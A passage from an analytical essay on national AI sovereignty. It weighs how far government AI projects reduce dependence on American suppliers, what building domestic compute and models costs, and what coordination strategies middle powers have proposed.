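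A buyer may get better protection by supplying something that the United States needs. Chavez sees this possibility in Pax Silica, an American-led declaration on AI supply chains. Members that make essential parts would have some power of their own, because a breakdown would hurt everyone. *What the American AI Exports Program Means for Europe* (2026), from the Berlin think tank GPPi, reports that Germany and the EU joined it in June. Most countries can't protect themselves this way, because they don't make anything as hard to replace as ASML's chipmaking machines.

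### How much independence the projects bring

Meinhardt and colleagues conclude that the big American companies' offers "often reconfigure, rather than eliminate, dependence". For example, a country that builds its own data center to escape Amazon's cloud may end up relying on Nvidia. Smaller companies that sell sovereign AI also tend to use American chips, clouds or models.

The study covers selected offers and relies on public information, so it cannot show what the contracts say or what would happen in a real dispute. Nvidia, Google, Microsoft and Amazon have all given money to the Stanford institute that published it, and one of its authors is a consultant to Google. That is a reason to be cautious about any praise for those companies, but the main finding is hardly in their interest.

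Its conclusion also leaves out the difference between cut-off leverage and entry leverage. Moving dependence from a cloud company to a chipmaker can greatly reduce cut-off leverage, even though the United States keeps its entry leverage over the next purchase.

CNAS's index has the same limitation. It counts a company that sold servers once and a company that runs a cloud every day equally as partners, although the second could do far more damage by leaving. It may also miss undisclosed suppliers. More than three-fifths of the national infrastructure and model projects in the index have a disclosed foreign partner, and four-fifths of those involve an American company, so about half of all the projects have a known American partner. Nvidia supplies 45 percent of the infrastructure projects.

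The share of projects with no disclosed foreign partner rose from 31 to 37 percent between April and August. Governments may be relying more on domestic companies, or they may be naming fewer suppliers. CNAS's investment totals are even harder to interpret because they mix early announcements with money already spent. The UAE and Japan account for nearly two-thirds of the total.

Liu and Turobov compared 117 policy documents with the 137 elements in their map of the AI supply chain to see whether governments are paying attention to the right dependencies. About a third of all references were to four elements: public investment, technical standards, rules on where data is held, and national datasets. About 45 elements, a third of the total, did not appear in any document.

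The pattern suggests that governments concentrate on familiar subjects and may overlook a part whose loss would stop a new data center from opening. However, a government does not need a policy on every chemical or cable, and mentioning one does not prove that it has acted. Governments may also overlook their own bargaining power. A country that packages chips or makes a specialized material can use that position in negotiations only if its officials know about it.

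### Whether the spending is worthwhile

Building their own computing capacity is expensive for governments, partly because small buyers pay more. Quartz argues that Amazon and Microsoft could provide the same capacity faster and more cheaply than governments starting from scratch, since they can bargain harder with Nvidia. European industry also pays roughly twice as much for electricity as American industry, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. The EU hopes to raise €200 billion for AI and build four or five very large data centers with about 100,000 processors each, which together would have fewer processors than SpaceX already has at Colossus 2.

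By June 2026, governments were also backing 21 projects to train models from scratch, more than twice as many as at the end of 2024. CNAS found that all such models lag far behind the frontier, and that about two-thirds have fewer than 70 billion parameters. For a ministry that must use one of them, independence means daily mistakes and lost time, even if no foreign government ever threatens it. Many of these projects probably repeat each other's work, which fits the warning by Clayton et al. that governments acting separately will spend too much on independence.

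GPPi thinks Europe must reduce some of its dependencies to limit American leverage, though it accepts that supporting alternatives could mean more investment and, for now, less capable technology. Partial independence can limit leverage because it lowers the earlier ceiling, *d × T + S*, on what a threat can extract. In the tax authority example, a tested copy of the systems cut the ceiling by $300 million. A copy that cost $100 million over its lifetime would pay for itself if there were at least a one-in-three chance of a threat that would otherwise extract the full amount. It could be worthwhile at lower odds if it also protected against ordinary failures or discouraged the threat.

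The case for domestic AI is much stronger for some projects than for others. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that domestic systems for running models in government and essential services would cost from tens of millions to the low hundreds of millions of dollars. Competing to build the most advanced models costs billions, and the spending has to continue every year. A backup system for payments or hospital records could greatly reduce a supplier's leverage, while a national chatbot that few people use would hardly affect it.

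A model one generation behind can also serve as the backup. Woodward and Rogoyski report that developers could now match a 2023 model for less than $10 million, even if the original cost tens of millions to train. Cyber defense is the main exception, because attackers may have newer models. Even there, Woodward and Rogoyski think older models are adequate for much of the work, such as sorting through logs and deciding which flaws to fix first.

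### Proposals for middle powers

Researchers who advise countries that are neither superpowers nor among the poorest mostly agree that full self-sufficiency in AI is impossible, but they disagree about how much a country can do alone.

Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that no middle power can match the United States or China individually, but that together they can keep a meaningful choice. In *Programmable Sovereignty*, García-Herrero and Dutta (2026) suggest coordinated specialization. The Netherlands might contribute chip machinery, for example, and South Korea memory. If a superpower cut off one member, the group could threaten to withhold supplies in return. But the Dutch and Koreans would have to risk their own exports to protect, say, Kenya's cloud services, so the threat might not be believable.

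Belli (2026), in *Operationalizing AI Sovereignty Through Agency, Interoperability, and Openness*, an essay for the Carnegie Endowment, proposes a framework that a country could start to apply on its own. It covers eight areas, including data, computing, energy, education and cybersecurity, which is a lot for a small government to improve at once. Interoperability, the ability of different suppliers' systems to work together, is probably the part that affects leverage most directly, because it shortens the time needed to replace a supplier. A government can often get it cheaply by writing common formats and export rights into a contract, but it has to do so before it buys, while the supplier still wants the sale.

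Woodward and Rogoyski's plan is easier to budget for. Besides domestic systems for running models, they suggest spending single-digit millions of dollars on each adapted national model and tens of millions a year on testing and training staff, though these are only order-of-magnitude estimates. If a government is short of money, they would put basic cybersecurity ahead of training a model, since most successful attacks still exploit ordinary weaknesses.

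Their plan also depends on diplomacy, because no local backup can replace the best models. Britain lost access to Fable in June despite its money, researchers and close alliance with Washington. Several countries negotiating together might get better terms than Britain could alone, but they would first have to agree among themselves. Galileo, also a joint project, took Europe about 17 years. A ministry can start testing a backup much sooner, without waiting for its allies.
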